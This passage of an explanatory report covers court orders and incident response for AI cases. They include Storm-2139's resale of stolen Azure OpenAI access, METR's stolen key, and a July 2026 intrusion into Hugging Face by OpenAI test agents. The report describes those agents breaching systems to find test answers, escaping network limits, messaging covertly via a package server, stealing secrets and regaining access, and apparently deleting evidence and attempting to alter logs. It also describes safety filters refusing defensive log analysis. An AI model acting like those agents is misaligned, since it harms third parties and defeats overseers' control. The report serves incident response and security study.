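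An instruction to the agent is the weakest of these measures because, unlike revoking a key, it works only if the agent being stopped carries it out correctly. The agent's reply is also the only confirmation that it did.

The restraining order complicated even a careful shutdown because it barred Brown from "interacting with" the agents. Typing "Stop working" is an interaction, and pausing an agent to copy its memory would also count if the order is read literally. The wording Faegre Drinker quotes has no exception for either action. A better order would expressly allow the steps needed to stop the agents and preserve their records, ideally under an examiner's supervision.

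### Which models the order reached

The order would plainly cover a model trained on Capconvert's client reports, but "with reference to" extends the ban much further. An engineer might develop an agent with reference to a document by reading it once, or perhaps just by remembering it. Unlike training, prompting does not normally change a model's weights, so an agent that once summarised a Capconvert file may retain nothing from it after the user clears its history. Yet the magistrate judge's reading covers any agent that had previously used the data. If the agent relied on a commercial model that many other people use, the order presumably froze only Brown's agent and not the underlying model, but the quoted wording does not make that distinction.

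Capconvert has a good reason to want such breadth, because if the order covered only files, Brown could delete them and keep a model trained on them. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes an experiment that supports this concern. Researchers gave GPT-4o and two other commercial models extra training in expanding plot summaries into full passages. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of books left out of that training. A version of GPT-4o given extra training only on Haruki Murakami's novels also reproduced text by unrelated authors, which suggests that its weights had contained the text since its original training. Beck Reed Riden sees no reason why confidential business information would behave differently. That conclusion seems hasty, since text from a famous book may appear many times in the original training data, while a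 small agency's reports may appear once or not at all.

There is also some precedent for restraining a product built with stolen information. Judge Higginson (2025), of the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, recounts how a trial judge barred Tata Consultancy Services from using the version of its software platform developed with a competitor's trade secrets. Tata appealed. The injunction was permanent and followed an eight-day trial and a finding of liability, so the case gives only limited support for a similar ban in the first days of a lawsuit.

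An early ban can stop lawful work before anyone has proved a theft. A model trained almost entirely on public or licensed data may still fall under the ban because of one file. Beck Reed Riden explains that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation under California law. If a developer used someone else's data or outputs only to test a finished model, the model's weights did not change, but a claimant could still say that the developer built the model "with reference to" that material.

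Other businesses may also depend on the model. Beck Reed Riden gives the example of a startup that builds a product on an open model without knowing that the developer extracted the model's abilities from another company's system. A court order against the developer would not normally bind an unconnected customer, but the customer could still lose the service it relies on.

This burden was probably small in Brown's case. When the court granted the preliminary injunction in May, it found that Signyl had no clients and had operated for only a couple of months. According to Tushnet, the court asked "just how much" an injunction would stop, even if it closed the business altogether. The same wording could do far more damage to an established company whose products all run on one disputed model.

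### Proving what a model learned from

Model weights do not include a list of the documents used to train them. In ordinary software, a claimant can sometimes find its own mistakes in a rival's product, as in a case cited by Beck Reed Riden in which Autodesk pointed to identical bugs that only wholesale copying of its code could have introduced. Such clear traces are rare in a model. An examiner can try to make it reproduce the claimant's documents, and a long exact match would be strong evidence. A failed attempt proves little, because the models in the book experiment produced almost no exact text before their extra training.

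Judges can also infer copying from speed. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang*, a 2019 dispute over self-driving cars, an expert testified that a competitor could not have independently developed the abilities it demonstrated ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day. The judge found this, along with details such as an unusual radar position, enough for a preliminary injunction. Developers with AI coding agents can now build software much faster, which weakens the inference, so a claimant would need an expert who accounts for those tools.

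The best evidence is usually the defendant's own training records, which show the datasets, the code and the date of each run. Beck Reed Riden recommends demanding their preservation by the day of filing, because defendants have the most reason to destroy them. California's Assembly Bill 2013 may help a little. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), it requires developers of generative AI that is publicly available to Californians to publish documentation about their training data. That documentation is unlikely to identify a single stolen folder, and the law may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

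Some courts have accepted narrower limits than a ban on disputed models. Mealey's *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (2026) reports an April injunction in California against using, disclosing or destroying a data company's confidential information, but its summary mentions no ban on models. At a hearing on 14 October 2026, OpenAI agreed not to use trade secrets that Apple accuses former employees of taking, and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. OpenAI denies the allegations. Judge Edward Davila called a proposal to inspect every device and repository containing Apple's secrets a "huge ask", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*.

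These narrower terms suit a large company with many lawful projects, but they could leave a model trained on stolen data in use. A reasonable compromise would be to freeze every disputed model for a short, fixed period while an examiner seals a copy and the defendant produces its training records. The judge could then release any model whose records show no use of the claimant's data, and let the defendant rebuild others from clean data. If the records are missing, the judge would have to decide how long the freeze can last, considering whether the defendant destroyed them or never kept any.

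## Microsoft and Storm-2139: cutting off stolen access to hosted models

xAI and Capconvert knew whom they wanted to restrain. When Microsoft went to court in December 2024 over stolen access to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it rents out OpenAI's models, it had only aliases, web addresses and a list of stolen keys. The order that Microsoft obtained therefore relied mostly on companies that nobody had accused of anything, such as those that host websites or keep the records for internet domains.

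### How the group resold access

According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of a group the company calls Storm-2139 collected API keys that customers had accidentally exposed online. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and sold them, and the buyers used them to make images that Microsoft prohibits, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports that some of the keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

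Buyers did not need to hold a key because the group ran reverse proxies, relays that accept a request, attach a credential, pass the request to the real service and send back the answer. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that one end of the route into Azure was a rented Amazon server in Virginia. The buyers' software therefore had to find the relay, and it did so through the domain name aitism.net.

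Microsoft discovered the misuse in July 2024. Masada, of the company's Digital Crimes Unit, writes in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft revoked the group's access on discovery and added safeguards. Microsoft didn't need a judge to do this, but the group could collect more keys as long as customers kept exposing them. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* also mentions evidence that the group targeted AI services from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, whose keys Microsoft could not revoke.

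About five months passed between the discovery and the lawsuit. Microsoft's general reason for such delays, according to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies*, is that it needs a comprehensive view of a group's infrastructure before a seizure can do much good. If Microsoft seized one domain and missed three others, the operators would be warned and could keep working. The delay seems acceptable for a service whose owner can revoke keys in the meantime, but it would be far too long for stolen weights.

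### An order against people without names

Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants, listed as "John Does", in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024. Its claims included computer intrusion, racketeering and trespass. The case (1:24-cv-02323) went to Judge Michael Nachmanoff and stayed sealed until 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024).

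The judge issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction. Microsoft has long used this sequence in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. In an earlier case, the court's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) combined a sealed emergency order with a demand that two unnamed defendants explain why a longer order should not follow. Secrecy matters more here than it did against Li, because an operator who learns of the application can move a website within minutes.

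A Microsoft spokesperson told CyberScoop that the order's main terms let Microsoft take over the domain, redirect its traffic and start gathering evidence early, and preserved evidence wherever the group's infrastructure was hosted. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in a similar 2025 case shows in detail how such terms work. Google had sued 25 unnamed defendants in that case over BadBox 2.0, a network of more than ten million infected devices.

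**Transfer of the domain.** The domain name system translates a domain name into a server's numeric address. Verisign keeps the master record of which name servers provide that translation for each name ending in .net, and whoever controls the record decides where visitors go. Verisign is based in Reston, Virginia, so the court had authority over it even if the site's operator lived in Austria, as Microsoft suspects. Microsoft also used Verisign's location to argue that the defendants had chosen to do business in Virginia. As a fallback, it argued that their contacts with the United States as a whole were enough to give the court jurisdiction over them.

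In the Google case, the domains had to move within three business days to a registrar (a company through which owners register domain names) of Google's choice. If the old registrar did not help, the registry had five business days to make the change itself. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts give orders to outsiders whose help is needed to make a ruling effective.

A domain transfer leaves the operator's server untouched. Anyone who knows the server's IP address may still be able to connect, and the operator can register another domain. The transfer is easy to reverse because the registry only has to restore the old record.

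Microsoft pointed aitism.net at a sinkhole, a server that receives traffic meant for somewhere else and does not pass it on. A buyer's software would keep calling the relay but reach Microsoft's investigators instead. Even a simple sinkhole can log the time and source IP address of each connection, which may reveal previously unknown users and machines.

The drawback is that the plaintiff collects this evidence itself. A sinkhole that accepts whole requests may receive what people typed, including people outside the lawsuit. Neither Microsoft nor CyberScoop mentions a limit on what the investigators could keep. A sensible order would restrict them to connection records unless the judge approves more.

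**Preservation at hosting companies.** Google's order asked hosts to disable the computers and storage linked to the listed domains and to preserve them completely. Asking for both is useful because a host might otherwise delete an abusive customer's account. The order also asked hosts to keep and hand over billing details, contact information and access logs, and not to warn customers until every step was complete. However, the judge only let Google serve the order on hosts "requesting" their best efforts. This is weaker than the direct command to the registries, and a host in another country may ignore it.

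**Expedited discovery.** xAI used early discovery to question Li, but Microsoft had nobody to question, so the useful targets were companies with records of the people behind the accounts. A registrar may have a payment card on file, and an email provider may have a recovery number. Ten weeks after suing, Microsoft had identified several of the Does. Besides discovery, it drew on the group's discussion boards, where people had been posting one member's real name.

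**Service abroad.** A court normally requires formal delivery of the papers before it decides a case against someone. The judge in Google's case had to find that traditional methods would be futile before accepting email to addresses found through hosting companies, publication on a website, and ordinary mail where Google had a postal address. Microsoft also uses web notices. In one from 2026, addressed to the people behind two families of malware, Microsoft lists where to find the documents and warns that the court may enter a default judgment against anyone who fails to respond. An operator who registered with a throwaway email address may never read the message, but will notice that the site has stopped working.

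The people behind such a site have the same right as Li or Sheu to ask the judge to lift the order. But doing so usually means revealing who they are, in a case where Microsoft has said it is preparing criminal referrals. Most will probably stay away, so the judge may hear only the plaintiff's version of the facts. This makes the security the plaintiff posts more important than usual. Google posted $75,000, which is not much for an order that could affect so many devices.

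### The amended complaint and what followed

On 27 February 2025 Microsoft filed a proposed amended complaint naming four people, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The complaint identified another person, linked to aitism.net, only by an alias and an apparent home in Austria. Three newly discovered users seemed to be in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft alleges that all three knowingly gained unlawful access, but it did not find that they had made any prohibited images. A user who thought they were buying from a cheap reseller might have a good defence to the claim that they acted knowingly.

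Microsoft dismissed its claims against one original defendant, DOE 2, to avoid "potential entanglements" between civil and criminal proceedings. It had traced DOE 2, whom it connects with the reverse proxy software, to Illinois. Li's Fifth Amendment objections show how such entanglements can slow a lawsuit, and civil discovery can also reveal to a suspect what investigators know. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Microsoft can sue again. The order no longer restrains DOE 2 as a defendant, although an injunction also binds people who know of it and act together with someone it restrains.

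The seizure and the unsealing led members to blame one another in the group's channels, and some published personal information and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers with tips, including one who wrote that a rival's proxy had more than 3,500 users. Microsoft presents this reaction as proof of deterrence, and the quarrels probably did damage the group. But suspects' tips about their competitors are unreliable and need to be checked against logs.

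No final judgment in the case seems to be public. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a catalogue that runs to June 2026, claims that the company cut off the group's revenue but gives no figures. It estimates that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 per cent after an earlier operation against sellers of fraudulent accounts. It also records arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt after two other seizures, but no arrests or sentences for Storm-2139.

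If the group moved to a new domain, Microsoft would need authority to seize that one too. Google has to ask its judge to add names to the list. In some of Microsoft's cases, a court monitor oversees the seizure of new infrastructure. One such arrangement, against a group of Chinese hackers, began with a 2021 order and ended in June 2025. This approach is quick and practical, but it is hard to call an emergency measure temporary when it keeps growing for more than three years.

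### When Microsoft cut off No-IP's customers

Seizing aitism.net carried little risk to outsiders because the group apparently used it for its own relay. Many criminals instead use services they share with the public. When Microsoft seized the domains of one such service, No-IP, in 2014, it disconnected a very large number of innocent users.

No-IP provides dynamic DNS. Most home internet connections have a numeric address that changes, and No-IP gives the customer a fixed hostname that always leads to the current one. People use these names to reach a home computer or run a small game server, but criminals also used them to stay in contact with infected PCs. As Krebs on Security (2014) reports, Microsoft told a federal court in Nevada that two families of malware relied on more than 18,400 No-IP hostnames. On 26 June 2014 the judge gave Microsoft control of 23 domains, which carried nearly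 all of No-IP's free service.

Microsoft planned for its name servers to send requests for the malicious hostnames nowhere and answer all other requests correctly, according to EFF, a digital rights group. Microsoft obtained the order in secret, and No-IP's chief executive learned of it only when he was served at his family home at 7 a.m. on Monday 30 June.

The filtering failed the same day. ITPro's *Microsoft calls halt to cybercrime ring takedown following website outages* reports No-IP's statement that Microsoft's servers could not cope with the billions of queries from No-IP's customers. About four million hostnames went offline. No-IP could find only a little more than 2,000 active hostnames on Microsoft's list, so by its count the seizure cut off roughly 2,000 hostnames for every malicious one still in use. These figures come from an angry company, but Microsoft's own number would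 still put the ratio above 200 to one. One Krebs on Security reader wrote that he did remote technical support for a living and had lost all 30 of his paid No-IP hostnames.

Microsoft soon announced that it had fixed the problem, which No-IP denied. No-IP had all its domains back by Thursday afternoon, a little over three days after the seizure, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft's seizure of No-IP domains disrupted criminals, innocents alike*. Returning the domains was technically simple, but it could not undo the disruption to customers, and it also restored the malicious hostnames unless No-IP blocked them.

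The seizure did hurt criminals. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky found that it had hit the Syrian Electronic Army and other groups they followed. It is less clear that it was necessary. Microsoft told the court that No-IP had consistently failed to deal with abuse. No-IP replied that Microsoft had never raised its concerns before that Monday, and that its staff answered abuse reports within 24 hours. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, sided with No-IP and called it very responsive. If he was right, Microsoft could have sent No-IP the list of hostnames and asked it to block them, using a court order only if that failed.

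Google's 2025 order includes a clause for bystanders like No-IP's customers. Hosts must move any content unconnected with the defendants to new domains, tell its owners where it has gone, and give them the name and address of a lawyer at Google's law firm. This is an improvement because bystanders get notice and someone to complain to, but it would have helped only partly in 2014. Customers would still have had to update every device and person using the old hostname, and no host could have made these moves quickly for four million names.

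Asking the operator of a shared service to disable the listed accounts is better than seizing its domain. Storm-2139, for example, distributed software through pages on GitHub and the text-sharing site rentry.org, and seizing either domain to remove one page would have repeated the No-IP mistake. If a plaintiff must take over a shared domain, the judge could require the plaintiff to show beforehand that its servers can handle the normal traffic, and to return the domain automatically if they fail.

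### METR's stolen key

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had an API key stolen in March 2026 in much simpler circumstances (METR, 2026). One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held the key, which gave access to publicly available models. A fault in the researcher's app silently disabled its login page and left the server open to the internet for several days. An intruder found the server, got an agent to reveal the key, and set up a way to return.

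The intruder used the key for three weeks and consumed credits with a commercial value of about $600,000. METR did not lose that amount, because the models' developer had given it the credits for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR found no sign that the intruder had reached sensitive information.

Once METR recognised the theft, it revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped and imaged the server, and replaced every credential on it. It also imaged the researcher's laptop before wiping it, told the model developer, and had an outside security firm check its findings. Disabling a key takes moments, so nearly all of the loss came from the three weeks before anyone knew about the theft.

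METR gives several reasons for the delay. Its staff routinely run huge evaluations and were used to strange error messages, including spurious warnings that they had reached a usage limit. Not everyone could see on its dashboard when the provider was turning requests away. METR also received no bill that might have alarmed someone, and it could not set a spending limit on this kind of key.

A smaller customer would have noticed sooner. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico whose stolen Google key was used to run up $82,000 in charges in two days in February 2026. Their daily loss was higher than METR's average of about $29,000, but even the first hour's charges would have stood out against their normal bill of $180 a month. An alarm set at ten times normal use would work for them, but it may never go off at METR, where a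 thief's heavy use can look like an evaluation.

A hard spending limit enforced by the provider would have been the surest protection, since it works even if nobody is watching. METR might reasonably object to a single limit for the whole organisation, because it could halt a legitimate evaluation halfway through. Giving each project its own key and budget avoids this. If the researcher's agents had needed $500 a day and their key had stopped there, three weeks of theft would have cost at most $10,500. The developer would have had to offer such limits on free credits too, which it had good reason to do because it was paying for the computing power.

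Comparing each key's use with a list of planned work would also have helped, because METR eventually identified the theft by realising that the increase in use was not part of any evaluation. Daily comparisons would have limited the theft to a day or two. Keys that expire quickly are less useful here than they sound, because the intruder could still get into the server and might have taken the replacement key. METR therefore had to secure the server as well as the key.

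METR has since added spending alerts where it can, begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys, and made its credentials expire sooner. An alert is weaker than a spending limit because someone has to read it and act, possibly in the middle of the night.

In May 2026, after a tip that hackers were targeting it, METR turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it investigated. It had not yet confirmed any breach. One of the tools it turned off had a flaw that exposed unpublished data. METR had not noticed the flaw, and it put the tool back online after a few days without anyone checking whether it was safe to restore. An independent researcher later found and reported the flaw. METR believes that no attacker used it.

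## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: isolating systems while keeping evidence

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face saw an unknown intruder, while OpenAI saw strange activity in its own test environment. The companies connected these events only on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, and could do so because both had kept evidence. Neither needed to go to court to contain the activity, because each controlled the machines it had to disconnect.

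### Hugging Face cuts the connection

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an IT firm's summary of Hugging Face's forensic report, dates the agents' first recorded action to 9 July. The last came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. Several monitoring tools had raised alerts before that, but nobody had rated them as serious enough or put them together while the attack was under way. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed the response.

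After cutting access, the company removed the intruder's footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the credentials it knew the intruder had reached. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, hired outside forensic specialists and told law enforcement. When it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it still did not know which AI model was behind it. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

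This protected Hugging Face but did not stop the agents at their source. OpenAI kept running the tests for another six days.

### OpenAI traces the attack to its own tests

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, and took control of one of the underlying machines.

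Early on 20 July, responders terminated six pods (groups of software containers) that the agents had created. They also removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories on an internal server called Artifactory. The server was meant to supply software packages to the test machines, but the agents had been using it to leave each other messages.

That day, OpenAI found credentials belonging to Hugging Face among files preserved from an outside storage account. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them. Willison (2026) reconstructs this exchange in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, using a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

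OpenAI used what it calls a controlled process to preserve the stolen files and then remove them from the storage account. If it had only deleted them, it might have taken much longer to make the connection. Hugging Face's record of the keys it had replaced was just as important, because even a revoked key can link two investigations.

OpenAI then blocked the test from running anywhere in the company. At first it cut off all outbound network access from the affected research workloads, and it eventually removed the package server from that environment. In its 21 July notice, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the new controls would slow research.

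### Locking up the research model

OpenAI also froze the experimental model that had driven most of the intrusion, which only a small number of its staff used. By 23 July the company had reportedly shut down all work with that family of models and locked down their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it. Four days later it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, which had been receiving little traffic.

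OpenAI moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. OpenAI took nine days after identifying its own agents to find the last checkpoint, even though it owned the systems and had the training records. A company searching for copies on a thief's machines would have neither advantage.

The freeze preserved the model as evidence. If the model had been deleted, no one could have rerun the tests under different conditions, for example to see whether stronger safeguards would have stopped the agents.

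OpenAI applied its restrictions unevenly. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells to the public, also took part in the intrusion, but OpenAI reports no effect on the availability of its products. It argues that the public version has safeguards that the test version lacked. Treating the models differently seems defensible, because the experimental model played the larger role and customers did not depend on it. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and no outside authority had to approve the decision.

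OpenAI's internal safety group and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the company's response. Researchers who lost access to the frozen models have no published way to appeal, and the restrictions have no fixed end date. OpenAI decides case by case which work can resume.

### The order of operations

When an intruder compromises a machine in a cloud account, responders normally cut its network access, then capture its memory and disks, secure the logs, revoke credentials and live sessions, and rebuild. This order limits what the intruder can do while responders collect the evidence that disappears fastest.

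A responder can isolate a cloud machine without logging in to it by changing its firewall rules through the provider's controls. The machine keeps running but can no longer reach the internet or neighbouring systems. Some cloud firewalls leave existing connections open after a rule change, so the responder has to confirm that those have ended. Even after isolation, the intruder can still use any copied credentials from elsewhere.

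**Memory and disks.** The machine has to stay on until the responder has captured its memory, which may contain open connections and decryption keys that are never written to disk. A snapshot, the cloud provider's copy of a virtual disk at one moment, does not normally include these. The responder therefore captures the memory separately, takes the snapshot, and copies both to another account, because an intruder with an administrator's password could delete any evidence kept in the original account.

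The logs also belong in a separate account, in storage where no one can change or delete them before a set date. On 19 July the agents obtained credentials for parts of OpenAI's security monitoring. OpenAI also found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their message logs during training and testing. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors saw, which is a strong argument for keeping logs out of reach of the system they record.

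Responders also need logs that go back far enough. OpenAI traced the first file that agents had left on the package server to 20 April, three months before it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. A system that kept logs for only 30 days would have lost those from April and May. Some cloud services record file access only if the customer has turned that option on, and turning it on after an intrusion does not recover records of earlier access.

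Memory and logs help show which credentials the intruder has, so it makes sense to capture both before finishing revoking those credentials. Responders also have to end live sessions, because tokens can remain valid after a password change. Even then, an intruder who has the signing key, the secret a system uses to make tokens it will accept as genuine, can keep making new ones.

OpenAI had this problem on 19 July, when agents running a different model found signing material that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache and used it to regain administrator access. Replacing the signing key would have invalidated all tokens made with the old one, so legitimate users would have had to log in again.

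A compromised machine's replacement should be built from clean software, because a snapshot of the old machine also contains whatever the intruder installed. OpenAI writes that it "reimaged" compromised machines. Reimaging usually means overwriting a disk with a fresh system, not copying it as forensic imaging does, so it should happen only after an examiner has a copy of the disk.

The damage from acting in the wrong order depends on the first step:

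| First step | Usually still available | Usually gone |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the machine and leave it running | Memory, disks and logs | The chance to see where the intruder would have gone next |
| Shut it down | Permanent virtual disks | Memory and any temporary disks |
| Delete it | Snapshots and logs already stored elsewhere | Memory, and often the disks |
| Delete a container | Logs and files already stored outside it | Memory and files kept only inside it |
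| Reinstall the system on the same disk | Earlier snapshots and outside logs | Memory and much of what was on the disk |

OpenAI's report describes preserving the package server's storage and the files in the outside account, but it does not mention capturing the memory of the six pods before responders terminated them. If responders did not capture it, losing that evidence may have been acceptable because the agents were still active and held powerful credentials. Responders may also have to revoke a key immediately if someone is using it to copy model weights or delete backups, even if they lose some evidence, because a stolen model cannot be retrieved.

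Evidence can also be lost while responders wait. Hugging Face recorded cleanup by the intruder on 13 July. At OpenAI, pods and disk volumes that the agents had created disappeared at 17:11 on 19 July, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests. The agents may have deleted them.

### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents and grouped them into some 6,280 clusters. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company as saying these were the actions "we were able to recover", so the true number may be higher. The company's first disclosure had reported a log of more than 17,000 events. According to a summary reposted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the reconstruction came from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running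 programs. The agents had worked from many short-lived sandboxes.

There was too much material for people to examine by hand in a reasonable time, so Hugging Face used language models to build the timeline, identify the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. It first tried commercial models through their providers' APIs, but safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. noze identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and says their filters treated analysing an attack like carrying one out.

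Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. The company says the analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company.

Hugging Face does not blame the providers for having safeguards, but it recommends that, before an incident, defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves. Providers could also approve trusted responders in advance, and OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the intrusion. Approval may prevent refusals, but the responder would still have to send sensitive evidence to another company. A self-hosted model avoids this, although a small organisation may not have the hardware to run a capable one.

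The analysis also uncovered most of the stolen secrets. An ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of them, because the agents had compressed and scrambled much of their traffic. The investigators found the rest after reproducing the key the agents had used to scramble the traffic. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials from the first search, most of the stolen ones might have kept working. Its decision to start replacing credentials more widely before the analysis was complete therefore looks sensible.

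Other records helped rule out damage. Network traffic logs showed that the agents had read from an internal database but had not copied it in bulk. The hashes of the company's published software also matched the expected values. On 16 July, Hugging Face could not yet say whether the intruder had reached customer data. By 27 July, it had confirmed access to five datasets containing solutions to hacking challenges, and found that its customers' other models and datasets were unaffected.

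### Who held the evidence

For evidence like this to be useful in court, investigators need a chain of custody, which is a record of who collected each item, when and how they collected it, and who handled it afterwards. In a cloud investigation, the record should include the original machine and account, the snapshot's identifier, a hash of the exported copy, and every transfer to another account. All times should be in one time zone. Both companies' timelines use UTC, which makes them much easier to compare.

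Good records are even more important when examiners use language models to analyze logs. An examiner should seal the raw logs before any model works on them, then link each finding to the original entries that support it. Another examiner can repeat the decoding with the same key and get the same result. A model's summary of the intruder's purpose is less reliable than the decoded data, because the model may have left out a crucial event or invented a connection.

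The evidence in this case was scattered across several organisations, and most of the public account comes from the two companies involved. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, but CrowdStrike was working to assist OpenAI's lawyers. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research independently reviewed the agents' behaviour, but their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned remedies (METR, 2026). The review therefore did not check whether OpenAI preserved the right evidence or contained the agents properly.

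### Warnings that OpenAI did not act on

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several opportunities to intervene before July. According to OpenAI, an agent used a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed token to look for a file on 13 May. Independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found signs of broader activity, and told Reuters that agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* says other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to map the network, but found no evidence that it led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May event and privately told Hugging Face about the new findings.

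Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised another alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and saw that agents were using the package server to communicate, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

The agents' activity overloaded the server on 4 July. The next day, OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Willison adds that OpenAI deleted the agents' messages. The company could still have preserved the evidence if it copied the storage first.

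OpenAI then rebuilt the server, fixed the weakness it had found and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July. The incident response leaders had not recognised the significance of the messages between agents, so the company blocked one route but left agents free to look for another.

Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the activity in May could have prevented the later breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI would also have had to stop the tests until it understood why agents kept getting around the restrictions, since the early July repairs held for less than two days.

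OpenAI's new procedure makes such a pause more likely. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitoring of the models' written reasoning reveals something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the teams should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert on 19 July came from a different tool, but a similar 30-minute limit would have stopped the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

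### Other people's accounts

Neither company controlled everything the agents were using. The agents had taken over a container belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, and used it to launch activity against Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had left an endpoint open to the internet and that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*).

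Who made the mistake matters little for containment. Hugging Face could block traffic from the container, but only Modal or its customer could isolate it and copy its memory and files. The customer may want its service back quickly, while investigators want everything left as it is. The provider can reduce this conflict by saving a copy and helping the customer restart in a clean container.

By 28 July, OpenAI had found that the agents accessed four accounts, each on a different outside service, during the Hugging Face incident. The agents used one account to relay traffic and store files for later steps, and another to store data, but only read from the other two. It would make sense to suspend an account that is relaying an attack, at least briefly. For an account that an attacker has only read from, replacing the exposed credential and saving the access logs would probably be enough, and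 the owner could keep working.

### Stopping an intruder or watching

Some responders prefer to watch an intruder before acting, because if they close one entrance too early, the intruder may switch to another that they haven't found. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes the agent rebuilding its access whenever defenders closed a path. OpenAI's partial repair on 5 July had a similar result. Watching can also reveal the outside accounts an intruder uses, like the storage account that eventually linked the two investigations.

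However, when the intruders are AI agents, the risk of watching them instead of shutting them out rises very quickly. By OpenAI's account, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On 11 July they carried out 7,677 recorded actions. People could not have followed these live, and even with AI assistance Hugging Face needed hours to make sense of the log. Microsoft could revoke stolen keys while it studied Storm-2139, but Hugging Face would have risked its own systems and its customers' data by continuing to watch.

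OpenAI decided on 27 June to let the test continue, but it gained few of the benefits of watching an intruder. Responders knew about the messages between agents, but those leading the incident response did not grasp their importance. To justify leaving an intruder active, a company should at least assign someone to follow the activity, prevent anything valuable from leaving, and set a time to end the intruder's access.

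A better default is to disconnect every affected system from the outside at the same time and leave the machines running. Investigators can still learn most of what the intruder did from the memory, disks and logs. Responders can no longer watch what the intruder does next, but if the company's model weights are within reach, the intruder could copy them while responders watch.

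## The Linwei Ding case: preservation requests and search warrants for cloud accounts

OpenAI and Hugging Face could save most of the evidence themselves because it was on machines they controlled. When a suspect keeps stolen files in a personal cloud account, the provider holds the data, and investigators need legal authority to get it. The prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer who copied confidential documents to his own cloud account, shows how this works in the United States. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026, and the judge later threw out seven of those convictions.

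### What Ding copied

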